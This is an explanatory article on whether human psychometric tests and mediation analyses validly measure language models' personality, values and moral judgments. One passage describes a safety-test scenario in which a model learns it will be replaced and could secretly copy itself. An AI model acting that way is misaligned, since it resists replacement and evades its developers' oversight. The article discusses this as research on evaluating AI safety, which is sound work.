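The position paper by Sühr and colleagues also compares people's and GPT-4's loadings for the personality item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". In a sample of 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so this trait explained about 36% of the variance in the answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25 (about 6% of the variance), and the item's loading on neuroticism was almost as high, at 0.24.

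Sühr and colleagues conclude that the item cannot measure GPT-4's personality, whether it works differently for the model or the model's answers do not follow the human trait structure at all. They compare using human tests on models to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. They want researchers to stop using human tests this way and develop new ones for traits on which models differ.

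Their example is weaker evidence than it looks, because standardised loadings depend on how much the respondents differ from one another. Suppose open-mindedness affected answers to the item equally in both groups, with the same amount of noise, but varied only about a third as much across runs as across people. The standardised loading would then fall from 0.60 to about 0.25 even though metric invariance held. Runs of one model tend to vary little, and the researchers had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4's answers to them never varied. They report that other set-ups, including personas, did not show invariance either.

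Lin takes a less restrictive position than Sühr and colleagues, arguing that researchers may adapt a human construct for models but should name it after the behaviour they measured, such as "response-organization tendency" instead of "conscientiousness". They should use the human name only if they have shown that the measurements are equivalent.

Both proposals leave open which group the model belongs to. Loadings and intercepts describe how answers vary across a group of respondents, so researchers cannot estimate them from a single model. To test the claim about care and the average American, they would need a sample of models, and Sühr and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what would make such a sample representative. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them built from a few pre-trained ones.

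### Do people meet the standard?

The tests that researchers want to use on models often fail to meet this standard with people. Two psychologists tried to fit the five moral foundations to answers from students in 27 countries, using a 20-item version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. They split the countries into three sets of nine. In every country in the first set, the analysis produced at least one correlation between foundations above 1, which is impossible. When they pooled the data from these countries, only 10 of the 20 items had their highest loading on the intended foundation.

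The psychologists then used the pooled data to build a revised model, which ran without such problems in six of the next nine countries. Across those six, the CFI was 0.870 with the same pattern of factors, 0.819 with equal loadings and 0.621 with equal intercepts. Both drops far exceed the limit of 0.01. In the last set, the revised model ran in only two of the nine countries.

The short questionnaire and its fixed item order may have contributed to these failures. The sample is probably not the main cause, because other questionnaires did better with the same participants. Even among American students, researchers found equal loadings but unequal intercepts when they compared Black and White respondents one foundation at a time. The score of "the average American" may therefore combine groups whose scores are not comparable.

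The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale has similar problems in translation. *Structural Validity Evidence for the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale Across 15 Languages* (Oshiro, McAuliffe and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 translations with the English version. Only six had the same factor pattern as the English, five of those also had equal loadings, and none had equal intercepts.

Oshiro and colleagues also estimated how much unequal measurement shifted average scores, since a failed test does not show the size of the error. For impartial beneficence, where totals can range from 5 to 35, the shift was about 0.3 points in the French version and 3.5 in the Russian one. An item about an obligation to donate a kidney was among the main sources of the Russian shift. Because the French shift was small, a French–English comparison of impartial beneficence might be reasonable even though the French version failed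 the scalar test. For instrumental harm, however, where totals range from 4 to 28, the French shift was about 2 points.

Some questionnaires do pass. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) introduces a scale of students' reliance on AI and tests it across gender, field of study and whether their parents had gone to college. The CFI never changed by more than 0.002. But these groups are all students, and they have much more in common than people in different countries do, let alone people and language models.

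So it would be unfair to reject comparisons with models while accepting every comparison between countries. But the failure of some comparisons between people doesn't make comparisons with models any safer. There is also reason to expect larger errors with models, because response bias contributed much more to their personality scores than to people's.

### Is invariance too much to ask?

Some researchers think the standard itself is wrong. Christian Welzel, a political scientist who studies values in large international surveys, argued with Brunkert and other colleagues in *Non-invariance?* (2021) that failed invariance tests are often uninformative, and that non-invariance has little effect on how country scores relate to other variables.

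In a later reply to critics, *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert argue that non-invariance results from differences between group averages on scales with fixed end points. For example, if half of a country's respondents say yes to a yes/no item, its variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If 95% say yes, the variance is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05, which leaves much less variation for the item to share with other items. The loadings can then differ between countries because the countries' averages differ, and that difference is what the researcher wants to measure.

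This argument could matter for models such as GPT-4 Turbo, which scored at the very end of the scale on every item about sadistic cruelty.

Bratt describes two further arguments from this side of the dispute. The first is that a score need not reflect a single underlying cause. For example, a survey can measure alcohol consumption by adding up units of beer and wine, even if people who drink more beer do not drink more wine. The second is that random errors cancel out when researchers average thousands of respondents, so a country's score can be accurate even if individual scores are not.

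Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that Welzel and colleagues do not give enough theoretical reason to treat values like units of alcohol. According to Bratt, Meuleman and colleagues also show with real data that relying on theory alone can produce biased measurements. The argument about averaging does not apply to errors that all respondents share, such as the models' 0.8 points in the example.

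Bratt looks for a middle position, using answers from 546,954 people in 39 European countries to questions about social and political trust. Simple country averages were almost indistinguishable from scores that allowed for unequal measurement. Bratt concludes that averages can be good enough to describe such differences, although they can make the results look more certain than they are. The data also show that passing an invariance test does not guarantee that the measurements are equivalent. Bratt's result is reassuring about comparisons of trust between European countries, but it does not estimate the error in comparing people with models.

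Kusano, Napier and Jost (2025) make a more general objection in *The mismeasure of culture*. They trace the invariance requirement to concerns about fairness in high-stakes decisions about individuals, such as selection tests. Comparisons between cultures have a different purpose. In a talk on the same argument, Kusano proposes that cultural constructs need not be invariant if group scores relate to outside measures as expected. *The mismeasure of comparability*, a commentary on their article, agrees that invariance should not be a precondition for comparison but questions whether correlations between country scores and outside measures can replace it.

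Didenko and colleagues brought this dispute into the study of language models in September 2026 with their GYROval benchmark. They point out that the human survey index behind one of its two scales is not invariant across countries either. Welzel, who created that index, rejects the requirement that it be invariant. For their own test, they distinguish the claim that models keep their rank order when conditions change from the claim that the models' scores stay at the same level.

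Their data support only the claim about rank order. When the model's role changed, for example from giving advice to acting on someone's behalf, agreement between the rankings was 0.74 on the scale for personal freedom and 0.51 on the scale for secular values. Identical rankings would give 1, and chance would give about 0.25. But average scores differed by more than a fifth of the scale between roles. On a scale from 0 to 1, GigaChat 2 Max's score shifted by 0.46 between advising and acting, while DeepSeek V3.2's shifted by 0.07. A claim that GigaChat is more secular or more freedom-loving than some group of people could therefore depend on the role the researcher chose.

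Stable ranks don't prove a shared construct either. A model that consistently preferred the second option would keep its high rank in every role, because that option nearly always raised the score. Didenko and colleagues also collected no human answers. They decline to place models on the well-known map of countries' cultural values because the models' scores are shares of choices, while the countries' positions are factor scores in different units.

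### Comparing only the items that work

If only some items fail the test of invariance, researchers can still compare averages under partial invariance. For example, if four care items have equal intercepts across the groups and two do not, the researcher lets those two intercepts differ and estimates the difference in concern from the other four items. A related method, alignment, looks for the solution in which as few items as possible differ substantially between groups. Its developers first suggested that comparisons are usually sound if no more than about 20% of the loadings and intercepts differ, and later allowed more.

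Researchers can also check the items one at a time. For each item, they measure the gap between the expected answers of people and models at the same level of the attribute. For the Oxford scale, Oshiro and colleagues found mostly small or medium gaps. This makes the failure easier to act on, since a researcher can see which items cause it.

All of these methods need some items that work equally well in both groups. Oshiro and colleagues chose theirs by asking bilingual experts which items were translated most accurately. People and models read the same English sentences, so there is no translation to check. If a model's tendency to agree affects every item, no item is a sound reference point, and an item-by-item test may miss the problem just as the scalar test did. Researchers would need pairs of opposite statements to estimate the bias directly.

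### The same problem between languages and versions

A comparison that involves only models can fail in the same way. Didenko and colleagues gave eleven models the same vignettes in English and Russian. Ten of the eleven moved towards personal freedom in Russian, and the average shift across the models was 0.029. No single model's shift was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The small shift is reassuring about this translation, but a stable average does not show that the items measure the same thing in both languages.

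The same problem can arise within a single language when a model answers as different personas. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) tested whether a scale worked the same way for simulated men and women, whose answers a language model had generated. The comparative fit index (CFI) was 0.954 when both groups had the same factor pattern, 0.953 when their loadings were also set equal, and 0.932 when their intercepts were too. Setting the intercepts equal lowered the CFI by 0.021, about twice the usual limit, so a difference between the two groups' average scores might not reflect a difference in the attribute being measured.

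Whether a comparison between model versions needs invariance depends on the claim. Lin treats checking whether scores change after an update as a matter of reliability. A researcher who interprets the change as a difference in moral concern may also need invariance between the versions. Suppose the old version's tendency to agree adds 0.5 points to every care item, and the new version's adds only 0.2. On a questionnaire without reverse-keyed items, the new version will score 0.3 points lower on care even if its concern has not changed.

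## If harm ratings statistically explain wrongness ratings, does harm drive the judgment?

Even if a model's harm and wrongness ratings are reliable and measure what their names suggest, a correlation between them does not show that the model condemns acts because of the harm. Psychologists who want to study the causal link often use mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the effect of one variable (X) on another (Y) passes through a third (M). In research on harm, X might be how disgusting an act seems, M how harmful it seems, and Y how wrong it seems.

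### How mediation analysis divides an effect

The standard method fits two regressions:

M = *a*X + *e*₁

Y = *c*′X + *b*M + *e*₂.

The coefficient *a* is the change in M that goes with a one-point rise in X. The coefficient *b* is the difference in Y between cases that have the same X but differ by one point in M. What remains of the link between X and Y once M is in the equation is *c*′. Putting the first equation into the second gives

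Y = (*c*′ + *ab*)X + *be*₁ + *e*₂,

so the total effect of X is *c*′ + *ab*. The part that runs through M, *ab*, is the indirect effect. Researchers usually recompute *ab* on thousands of random resamples of their data and report mediation if 95% of the results lie in a range that excludes zero.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, give an example from a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees. X is an employee's attitude to organisational change, M is engagement with work, and Y is self-rated performance, all in standard deviations. The estimates are *a* = 0.42, *b* = 0.39 and *c*′ = 0.21. The indirect effect is 0.42 × 0.39, or about 0.16, out of a total effect of 0.37. Engagement therefore statistically accounts for a little under half of the link between attitude and performance.

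Nothing in this arithmetic establishes that engagement improves performance. The researcher assumed the direction of each effect before fitting the regressions.

### Disgust, harm and condemnation in people

In *Harm Mediates the Disgust-Immorality Link* (2016), Schein, Ritter and Gray applied the method to acts that other psychologists had treated as harmless, including gay marriage, sacrilege and various sex acts. They compared two accounts of why people condemn such acts. In one, disgust leads directly to condemnation, and people bring up harm afterwards to justify themselves. The researchers expected that adding harm to the regression would hardly change the link between disgust and condemnation if this account were true, but would shrink or remove it if the other account, dyadic morality, were true.

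In all three studies, perceived harm mediated the link, and in many cases controlling for it removed the link completely. Anger and the weirdness of the act also helped predict condemnation.

The choice of harm measure affects how much these results can show. The first study, which 187 Americans completed online, used a scale of belief in a dangerous world to measure harm. The scale has no questions about gay marriage, so the answers are less likely to reflect a participant's judgment of it. But that also makes the scale a fairly indirect measure of how harmful someone thinks gay marriage is.

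Critics have questioned whether harm alone drives judgments of wrongness. In 2019, Jared Piazza and colleagues compared several appraisals of wrongdoing and found that both injustice and harm mattered. Unjust acts usually hurt someone, so if a study measures only harm, the harm rating can reflect the influence of injustice.

In 2015, Edward Royzman and colleagues studied responses to a well-known story about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, with no bad consequences. Many of the people who condemned the siblings did not believe the act would be harmless. This finding supports the claim that readers see harm where researchers intended none, and it weakens the use of such stories as proof that people condemn harmless acts. It does not show whether readers began to doubt that the act was harmless before or after they condemned the siblings.

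Experiments provide better evidence than regressions about whether harm drives moral judgment. Schein and colleagues cite earlier work in which telling participants that an act made others suffer led them to condemn it strongly. They also cite a meta-analysis of experiments that induced disgust by unrelated means, such as a bad smell. The estimated effect on moral judgment was so small that it was no longer significant after a correction for unpublished results. But as Schein and colleagues acknowledge, nearly every moral psychologist already accepts that added harm makes an act seem worse. The dispute is about whether people condemn acts like sacrilege because they see harm in them without being told of any.

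According to dyadic morality, seeing an act as wrong can also lead people to perceive harm in it. In one experiment that Schein and colleagues describe, people saw more suffering in children's faces just after reading a word for a supposedly harmless offence, such as masturbation. They take this as evidence that perceptions of harm are fast and intuitive. But we would equally expect this result if the offence first seemed wrong and that made people see suffering.

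If both effects exist, the first regression needs another term:

M = *a*X + *d*Y + *e*₁.

There are now six unknowns: *a*, *b*, *c*′, *d* and the variances of the two errors. Apart from the variance of X, the data provide only five quantities, which are the variances of M and Y and the three covariances. Many combinations of values will therefore fit the data perfectly, including some in which harm has no effect on wrongness. So if the theory that predicts harm's mediating role is right, the usual regressions cannot measure that role.

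### The same numbers with no effect of harm

Mediation analysis can go badly wrong even without a loop. Suppose each act produces a general sense of badness, *g*, and both ratings merely report it:

*g* = X + *u*

harm rating = *g* + noise

wrongness rating = *g* + noise.

Here X might be a change to a vignette that makes the act one point worse. The part of badness that X doesn't explain, *u*, has a variance of 1. The noise in each rating has a variance of 0.25 and is unrelated to anything else. In this example, harm and wrongness have no effect on each other.

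A one-point rise in X raises both ratings by one point, so *a* = 1 and the total effect is also 1. To find *b*, compare acts with the same X. Their harm and wrongness ratings now have only *u* in common, so the covariance of the ratings is 1. The variance of the harm rating is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. Therefore

*b* = 1 / 1.25 = 0.8

*ab* = 1 × 0.8 = 0.8

*c*′ = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

A researcher would report that 80% of the effect on wrongness passes through harm. A larger sample would only make the estimate of 0.8 more precise.

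The error arises because the harm rating contains information about badness that X does not. If the harm rating had no noise, *b* would be 1 and *c*′ would be 0. So the link between X and wrongness can disappear when the harm rating is added to the regression, just because the "harm" rating is an excellent measure of general badness.

In this example, making wrongness the mediator and harm the outcome would again give an indirect effect of 0.8. A researcher could then conclude just as confidently that acts seem harmful because they seem wrong.

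A similar calculation undermines Schein and colleagues' contrast between the two accounts. Suppose the rival account is right, so that disgust causes condemnation and people then adjust their harm rating to match. Let wrongness be X + *u* and harm be the wrongness rating plus noise, with the same variances as before. Adding harm to the regression still reduces the coefficient on disgust from 1 to 0.2. A harm rating that people adjust only after condemning an act can therefore produce the pattern that Schein and colleagues took to favour dyadic morality. They acknowledge that their regressions cannot provide strict causal evidence, and that earlier studies on the other side could not either.

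### What would have to be true

Kosuke Imai and colleagues set out in 2010 the assumptions under which an indirect effect has a causal meaning. Let M(*x*) be the harm rating a respondent would give if X were *x*, and let Y(*x*, *m*) be the wrongness rating the respondent would give if X were *x* and perceived harm were *m*. Leaving out measured background variables, the assumptions are

{Y(*x*′, *m*), M(*x*)} ⊥ X

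Y(*x*′, *m*) ⊥ M(*x*) | X = *x*,

where ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". The upper line requires X to be unrelated to how respondents would have answered, and random assignment of X ensures this. According to the lower line, perceived harm must be as good as random among respondents with the same X. Random assignment of X does nothing to ensure that. In the counterexample, general badness violates it, because *u* affects both ratings even when X is fixed.

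Imai and colleagues also proposed a way to check how fragile a result is. The researcher assumes that the errors in the two regressions have some correlation *ρ*, and finds the value of *ρ* at which the indirect effect would disappear. For linear regressions, this value is the correlation that remains between M and Y after accounting for X. In the counterexample it is 1/1.25, or 0.8. A correlation of 0.8 is easy to imagine between two ratings that the same respondent gives to the same act, though it might sound implausibly high for two unrelated variables.

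The natural solution is to manipulate harm itself, but John Bullock, Donald Green and Shang Ha warned in 2010 that an intervention meant to change one mediator often changes others. For example, adding a sentence about a victim's injuries makes an act more harmful, but it may also make the offender seem crueller.

They also warn that the effects may differ from person to person. Suppose that for half the respondents, X raises perceived harm by one point, but harm has no effect on wrongness. For the other half, X has no effect on perceived harm, but each point of harm adds a point of wrongness. The average *a* and the average *b* are both 0.5, so the estimated indirect effect is their product, 0.25, even though X changed no one's judgment through harm.

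### When a language model gives both ratings

If a model rates harm and then wrongness in the same context, it may adjust the second rating to fit the first. Suppose a researcher repeats exactly the same prompt at a temperature above 0, and the model writes no reasoning. The harm rating then varies only by chance, as in a small randomised experiment, so any relation between the two ratings across runs is a causal effect of the first written number on the second. This shows that the model keeps its answers consistent, but not whether the harm in the story influenced either rating.

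Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested whether the shared context matters, though with the workplace survey rather than moral questions. They had 37 language models answer the survey in the role of the real employees, and five of the models also answered it in several separate calls. Splitting it into three calls changed the models' scores by an average of 0.24 to 0.35 on a standardised scale, and splitting it into twelve changed Llama 4 Maverick's scores by 1.26. These figures are the average change divided by how much the change varied between personas, so a small but uniform change can look large. They are still good evidence that a model's answers depend on which other answers it can see.

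A model may also have learned the theory under test. Many papers and textbooks claim that people condemn what they find harmful, and training on these texts could lead a model to produce ratings that match the theory. Checking whether the model has memorised the test items would not rule this out. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė asked models to recall the items of their questionnaires, no model reproduced more than 4.7% of them nearly word for word. Yet one model, GLM 5.1, described the structure of the performance questionnaire in English but could not give the Lithuanian wording.

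The human studies mostly analyse differences between people, but a study of one model needs another source of variation, such as personas or vignettes. With personas, the coefficients describe the model's predictions of how different kinds of people answer. With vignettes, they describe how acts differ, which is closer to what "the model judges by harm" means. But a vignette about torture also differs from one about queue-jumping in its vocabulary, the offender's intentions and how often people condemn such acts in print. Any of these differences could act as *g*.

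### Mediation paths that people do not show

The workplace survey is a useful test of how much we can infer from a realistic indirect effect, because we can compare the models' answers with those of the real employees. When the 37 models answered as these employees, 36 of them reproduced the positive indirect effect of attitudes on performance through engagement. In most models the effect was too large, with a median of 0.42 compared with 0.16 in the real employees.

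Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė then tested seven other combinations of three scores. In the human data, the indirect effect for each combination was below 0.10 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. They counted a model as fabricating a path if its indirect effect for that combination was significant and above 0.10. The median model fabricated two of the seven paths. When they pooled all the models' answers, four of the seven appeared.

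One of those four paths runs from what employees think about change, through how they feel about it, to how well they do their tasks. The indirect effect was 0.05 in people and 0.23 in the models' pooled answers. Only four of the 37 models showed this path individually, so some of the pooled effect probably comes from differences between models rather than between the simulated employees.

These figures come from a corrected version of the audit. In the original scoring, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė flipped the human answers to 13 reverse-keyed items but not the models' answers. Correcting this moved the main indirect effect further from the human value for 30 of the 36 models they rescored, so the error had made mediation in those models look more human than it was.

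Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė examined GPT-5.4 mini again in their second audit. Its indirect effect for the main path differed from the full human sample's by only about 0.04. The effect calculated from the real answers of the 100 employees it was imitating differed by about 0.15, because 100 people are a small sample. The model was therefore closer to the full sample on this measure than the employees were, but its simulated answers also contained six of the seven paths that were absent in people.

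The separate relations behind the indirect effect were wrong too. In GPT-5.4 mini's answers, attitudes and performance correlated at 0.75, compared with 0.37 in the human data. Attitudes predicted performance better than engagement did, whereas the reverse was true for people. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted a regression to the model's answers and used it to predict real employees' performance, it did far worse than guessing the average for everyone. So data can produce a realistic value of *ab* even when the relations between the variables are unrealistic.

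MiniMax M3 matched the human indirect effect even more closely and fabricated only one of the seven paths. However, a regression fitted to its answers also predicted real performance worse than the average did. A statistical procedure fitted to the human answers, without a language model, fabricated none of the seven.

The human sample of 263 may have been too small to detect real effects on some of the seven paths, and the estimated effect on one of them was 0.09. With 100 simulated employees, a single model's count of false paths could easily change by one. But small undetected human effects are unlikely to explain six false paths out of seven.

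A general tendency like *g* is a better explanation. The models' answers to different parts of each questionnaire moved towards what Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė call "a single evaluative axis". If a model treats a simulated employee as a good worker and raises all the favourable scores together, almost any three scores will show mediation.

A model doesn't need to see its earlier answers for this to happen. The second audit included 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each point on the rating scale and write no text. One model's rounded answers stayed the same 98% of the time when the researchers split the questionnaire into three requests, so its answers hardly depended on the other items. It still fabricated four of the seven paths. Across all 14 models, a single dimension accounted for 52% to 85% of the variance in the expected ratings, and 12 of the models fabricated at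 least one path. Collecting each rating in a separate context would stop one written rating from influencing another, but would probably leave the general tendency in place.

### Similar verdicts with different motives

The audits are about work, and they vary the persona. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) studies a moral judgment and varies the act. In its scenario, a hospital physician learns that a colleague has been billing an insurer for treatments that never took place. Depending on the version, the physician keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper.

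Two published samples of 125 and 742 people had rated the physician's moral character and four motives: duty, a wish to help others, self-interest and hostility towards the colleague. Wu and Dreher gave the same task to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-120b, none of which is a current frontier model.

In the comparison with the smaller sample, the models' average character ratings for the four versions correlated with the human averages at 0.90 to 0.95. With only four averages, a correlation can be high despite large differences between the models' ratings and the human ones. Llama's correlation was 0.92, although it rated the physician who went to the newspaper no higher than the one who kept quiet.

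The motive ratings differed much more. The table shows how these ratings, on a scale from 1 to 6, changed when the physician reported the fraud in any way instead of staying silent.

| Rating | People | Range across the five models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
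| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People thought a whistleblower had a better character than someone who stayed silent, but was somewhat more hostile and had no greater wish to help. Every model rated the whistleblower as more helpful.

In the mediation equations, reporting the fraud is X, the wish to help is M and moral character is Y. For people, *a* is about zero, so the indirect effect through the wish to help is also about zero, whatever the value of *b*. For the models, *a* is well above zero, and an analysis could attribute a good part of their higher character ratings to the wish to help. Models and people would then reach the same verdict, apparently for different reasons. Similarly, a model could rank acts by wrongness just as people do while its harm ratings followed a different pattern.

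The relation between hostility and character also differed between people and models. People who saw more hostility in the physician gave lower character ratings, with a coefficient of about −0.14. In four of the five models the relation was significantly weaker, with coefficients between −0.07 and +0.01. When Wu and Dreher reduced the model data to the size of the human sample, this difference held up well for DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b, but for GPT-4o it was significant in only 59% of the reduced samples.

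Part of the difference could come from how the models use the scale. Many of their ratings were at or near the maximum, and such a narrow range can weaken the relations between ratings. Depending on the model, 45% to 71% of responses gave all three duty items the top score. But the narrow range cannot explain why helpfulness rose in every model and stayed flat in people.

Each response contained all 28 ratings, so Wu and Dreher treat the coefficients for both people and models as associations between answers given together, and they do not call any of their results mediation.

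### Harm or "botherness"?

Two studies of how models judge strange or offensive acts seem to contradict each other. In *Sparks of Rationality*, harm and condemnation rose together. The other study tested language models for moral dumbfounding, the state of being sure that an act is wrong without being able to say why. It found that "botherness", or how bothersome an act is, predicted wrongness ratings and harm did not. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues reported a similar result in 1993. Among people who condemned offensive but supposedly harmless acts, emotional reactions predicted moral judgments better than perceived harm did.

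Both results can be correct, because the studies use different kinds of act. Tak and colleagues mixed cruelty and cheating with impurity, so harm varied a great deal. Dumbfounding stories are written to contain no harm, so harm varies too little to predict much. Suppose each point of harm always adds 0.8 points of wrongness on a scale from 0 to 10, and everything else affecting wrongness has a standard deviation of 1.5. In a mixed set of vignettes where harm has a standard deviation of 3, harm and wrongness correlate at 0.85. In a set of "harmless" stories where harm has a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation is only 0.26. A small study could easily miss that second correlation, even though harm affects wrongness equally in both sets.

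When a story states that nobody was hurt, the harm question may test only whether the model has read that statement. Human readers can doubt the statement, as Royzman's participants did. If a model rates the harm as low and the act as wrong, it may be condemning the act for a reason other than harm. Or it may be answering the harm question from the text and the wrongness question from what it has learned about such acts in general.

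Harm's apparent effect also depends on whether the analysis includes other predictors. In a simple correlation, everything harm shares with wrongness counts toward harm. When a regression also includes botherness, the more precise measure of general badness tends to get the larger coefficient. In the counterexample, suppose *g* has a variance of 1, botherness measures it with a noise variance of 0.25, and harm measures it with a noise variance of 1. The regression then gives botherness a coefficient of 0.67 and harm one of 0.17. In a modest sample, only botherness might be significant, though neither rating affects wrongness.

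"This bothers me" and "this is wrong" are nearly the same complaint, so a strong relation between them may tell us little about how the model reached either answer. The dumbfounding result therefore does not show that a feeling of being bothered drives the model's judgment, any more than Tak and colleagues' result shows that harm does.

### Designs that could tell the difference

A first improvement is to ask for each rating in a separate context, so that some runs rate only harm and others rate only wrongness. A written harm rating then can't influence a wrongness rating. The researcher averages each vignette's harm and wrongness ratings over runs and correlates the two averages across vignettes. If this correlation is much lower than when the model gives both ratings together, consistency between written answers produced part of the original correlation.

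Researchers can also ask the two questions together in both orders. If the wrongness ratings change when the harm question comes first, either that question or the model's answer to it affects them. To separate these two effects, researchers can write a randomly chosen harm rating into the prompt as though the model had already given it. If the model rates the same act as more wrong after an inserted "6" than after an inserted "2", it is responding to the number. Researchers can also do the reverse and insert a wrongness rating before the harm question. If the inserted numbers have effects of about the same size in both directions, a mediation analysis of ratings given together would be close to meaningless.

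These designs deal with influence between the answers, but a general sense that the act is bad would still affect both ratings. To test for that, the researcher has to assign information about harm at random. Each act appears in versions that differ only in the consequences they describe for the victim, and the model rates the wrongness of each version without being asked about harm.

The two explanations now predict different wrongness ratings. Suppose the added information raises the harm rating by 2 points when the model rates harm in a separate run. If perceived harm affects wrongness ratings as strongly as the regression estimated (*b* = 0.8), the wrongness rating should rise by 1.6 points. It should not change if the regression only reflected general badness and the added information leaves general badness unchanged.

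In practice, news of an injury will usually make the whole story sound worse, which is the difficulty Bullock and colleagues described. The design therefore needs a comparison version that adds something equally unpleasant or strange but harmless. For example, one version could mention a victim's broken arm and the other a revolting smell. If both details raise the wrongness rating by the same amount, the model is probably responding to unpleasantness. If the broken arm raises it much more, harm is a better explanation, although the injury may still have changed how the model sees the offender's intentions.

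Dyadic morality is also a reason to test whether wrongness affects perceived harm. The researcher could randomly tell the model that a community regards an unfamiliar act as either deeply immoral or perfectly acceptable, keep the stated consequences the same, and ask only about harm. If the harm ratings rise with the community's disapproval, wrongness affects perceived harm in the model too. Harm could still affect wrongness, but the correlation between them would exaggerate that effect.

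One problem that Bullock and colleagues raise is easier to solve with language models. The same model can judge every version of an act, each in a fresh context, so researchers can estimate the effect of harm for each model and each act. They can then check whether an average hides differences between models, such as one that responds strongly to injuries and another that ignores them.

These experiments all change the model's input, so they show which information affects the verdict, but not whether the model forms anything like a perception of harm in reaching it. To test that, researchers would have to intervene on the model's internal activity.

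## Do questionnaire scores predict what the model does?

Suppose a model strongly agrees that compassion is the most important virtue, and a company wants to use it to answer letters to an advice column. The company needs to know whether the model's advice will be compassionate. The analyses so far cannot show this, because they mostly compare a model's answers to some test items with its answers to others.

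### Convergent, discriminant and predictive evidence

Psychologists find out what a score means by relating it to other measures. For a care score, convergent evidence is a correlation with another measure of care, or with something theory connects to care. Discriminant evidence is a weak correlation where theory predicts no relation, for instance between the care score and the length of the model's answers. Predictive evidence is a correlation with something the model does outside the test, such as the advice it gives.

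A bias towards high ratings can make two questionnaires agree, but it cannot link a questionnaire to written advice, which has no rating scale.

A model's score on a care questionnaire could predict its answers to other care questionnaires but nothing else. It would then be fair to say that the model "endorses statements about care." Saying that it "cares about suffering" implies that suffering also affects how it responds in conversations without a questionnaire, and the score would not support that.

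The gap between answers and behaviour may be widest for agents, which are models connected to software that lets them act, for example by running code. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) contrast two ways of presenting the same situation. In the questionnaire version, a model reads that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it would. An agent at work would instead receive a cheerful email about tomorrow's upgrade to a new model, along with lunch plans and a fire safety policy, and nobody would ask it a question or list its options. They concede that their case is preliminary and that only experiments can show how far answers generalise.

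### Reference letters, neighbourhoods and advice

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* They gave 17 models a 22-item test of sexism, an 8-item test of racism and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Most were open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and two were versions of Gemini 2.5.

Jung and colleagues first tested reliability, which they measured as the share of the models' answers that stayed the same when the prompt changed. Replacing a colon with a question mark usually made little difference. Rewording the items changed more answers, but people also answer reworded items differently. The researchers therefore recruited 150 Americans to answer both the original and the reworded items, and kept the 144 who passed the attention checks. Compared with these people, they judged the models'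 consistency acceptable.

Reversing the order of the answer options changed more answers. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19% of its answers on the sexism test, about what random choice among six options would produce. Gemma 3 1B kept none on the racism test, which suggests that it chose options by their position. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the models kept between 40% and 72% of their answers.

The convergent evidence was as predicted. Sexism and racism scores correlated at 0.47, authority and benevolent sexism (the belief that women are pure and need men's protection) at 0.43, and fairness and hostile sexism at −0.37. A tendency to agree could explain the 0.43, because agreement raises the score on every authority item and on eight of the eleven benevolent sexism items, but it would not explain the negative correlation. Even if the 17 models were independent, a correlation would have to reach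 nearly 0.5 to be statistically significant, and these models are related.

Jung and colleagues then gave the models one practical task for each test:

- For sexism, each model wrote 48 reference letters, half for a woman called Kelly and half for a man called Joseph. The score measured how far the wording followed gender stereotypes.
- For racism, each model answered 200 requests for neighbourhood recommendations, in which the user was either white or black. The score was the difference in how well-off the recommended neighbourhoods were.
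- For morality, each model gave advice on everyday dilemmas. GPT-4o judged whether the advice favoured the action that fitted a given moral foundation.

One model failed to follow the instructions, leaving 16. Sexism and racism scores correlated negatively with the behaviour they should have predicted, so models that scored as less prejudiced tended to show more bias in the tasks. For the five moral foundations, the correlations were negative or weakly positive.

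An earlier version of the paper lists advice scores for twelve models. The table gives the lowest and highest shares of dilemmas in which a model's advice fitted the foundation.

| Foundation | Dilemmas | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Care | 37 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Fairness | 43 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Loyalty | 43 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Authority | 60 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Sanctity | 44 | 0.39 | 0.57 |

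The models differ very little. On care, the highest and lowest models differ by about seven dilemmas out of 37. When two of the researchers checked 100 pieces of advice, GPT-4o agreed with them on 88%. At that rate, it would misjudge four or five of the 37. A questionnaire could hardly predict differences this small and noisy, even if it measured care well.

### A questionnaire written for language models

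Questionnaires designed for humans may also measure the wrong attributes in language models. Contreras, whose five factors came from items about chatbot behaviour, tested whether a questionnaire built for models predicts their behaviour better. The same 25 models answered 20 ordinary requests five times each, for a total of 2,500 responses. One request was for restaurant recommendations, which left room for strong opinions. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the responses on the five traits, and three language models rated all of them.

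The human raters and the model judges agreed moderately well about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51. The models' questionnaire scores had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18).

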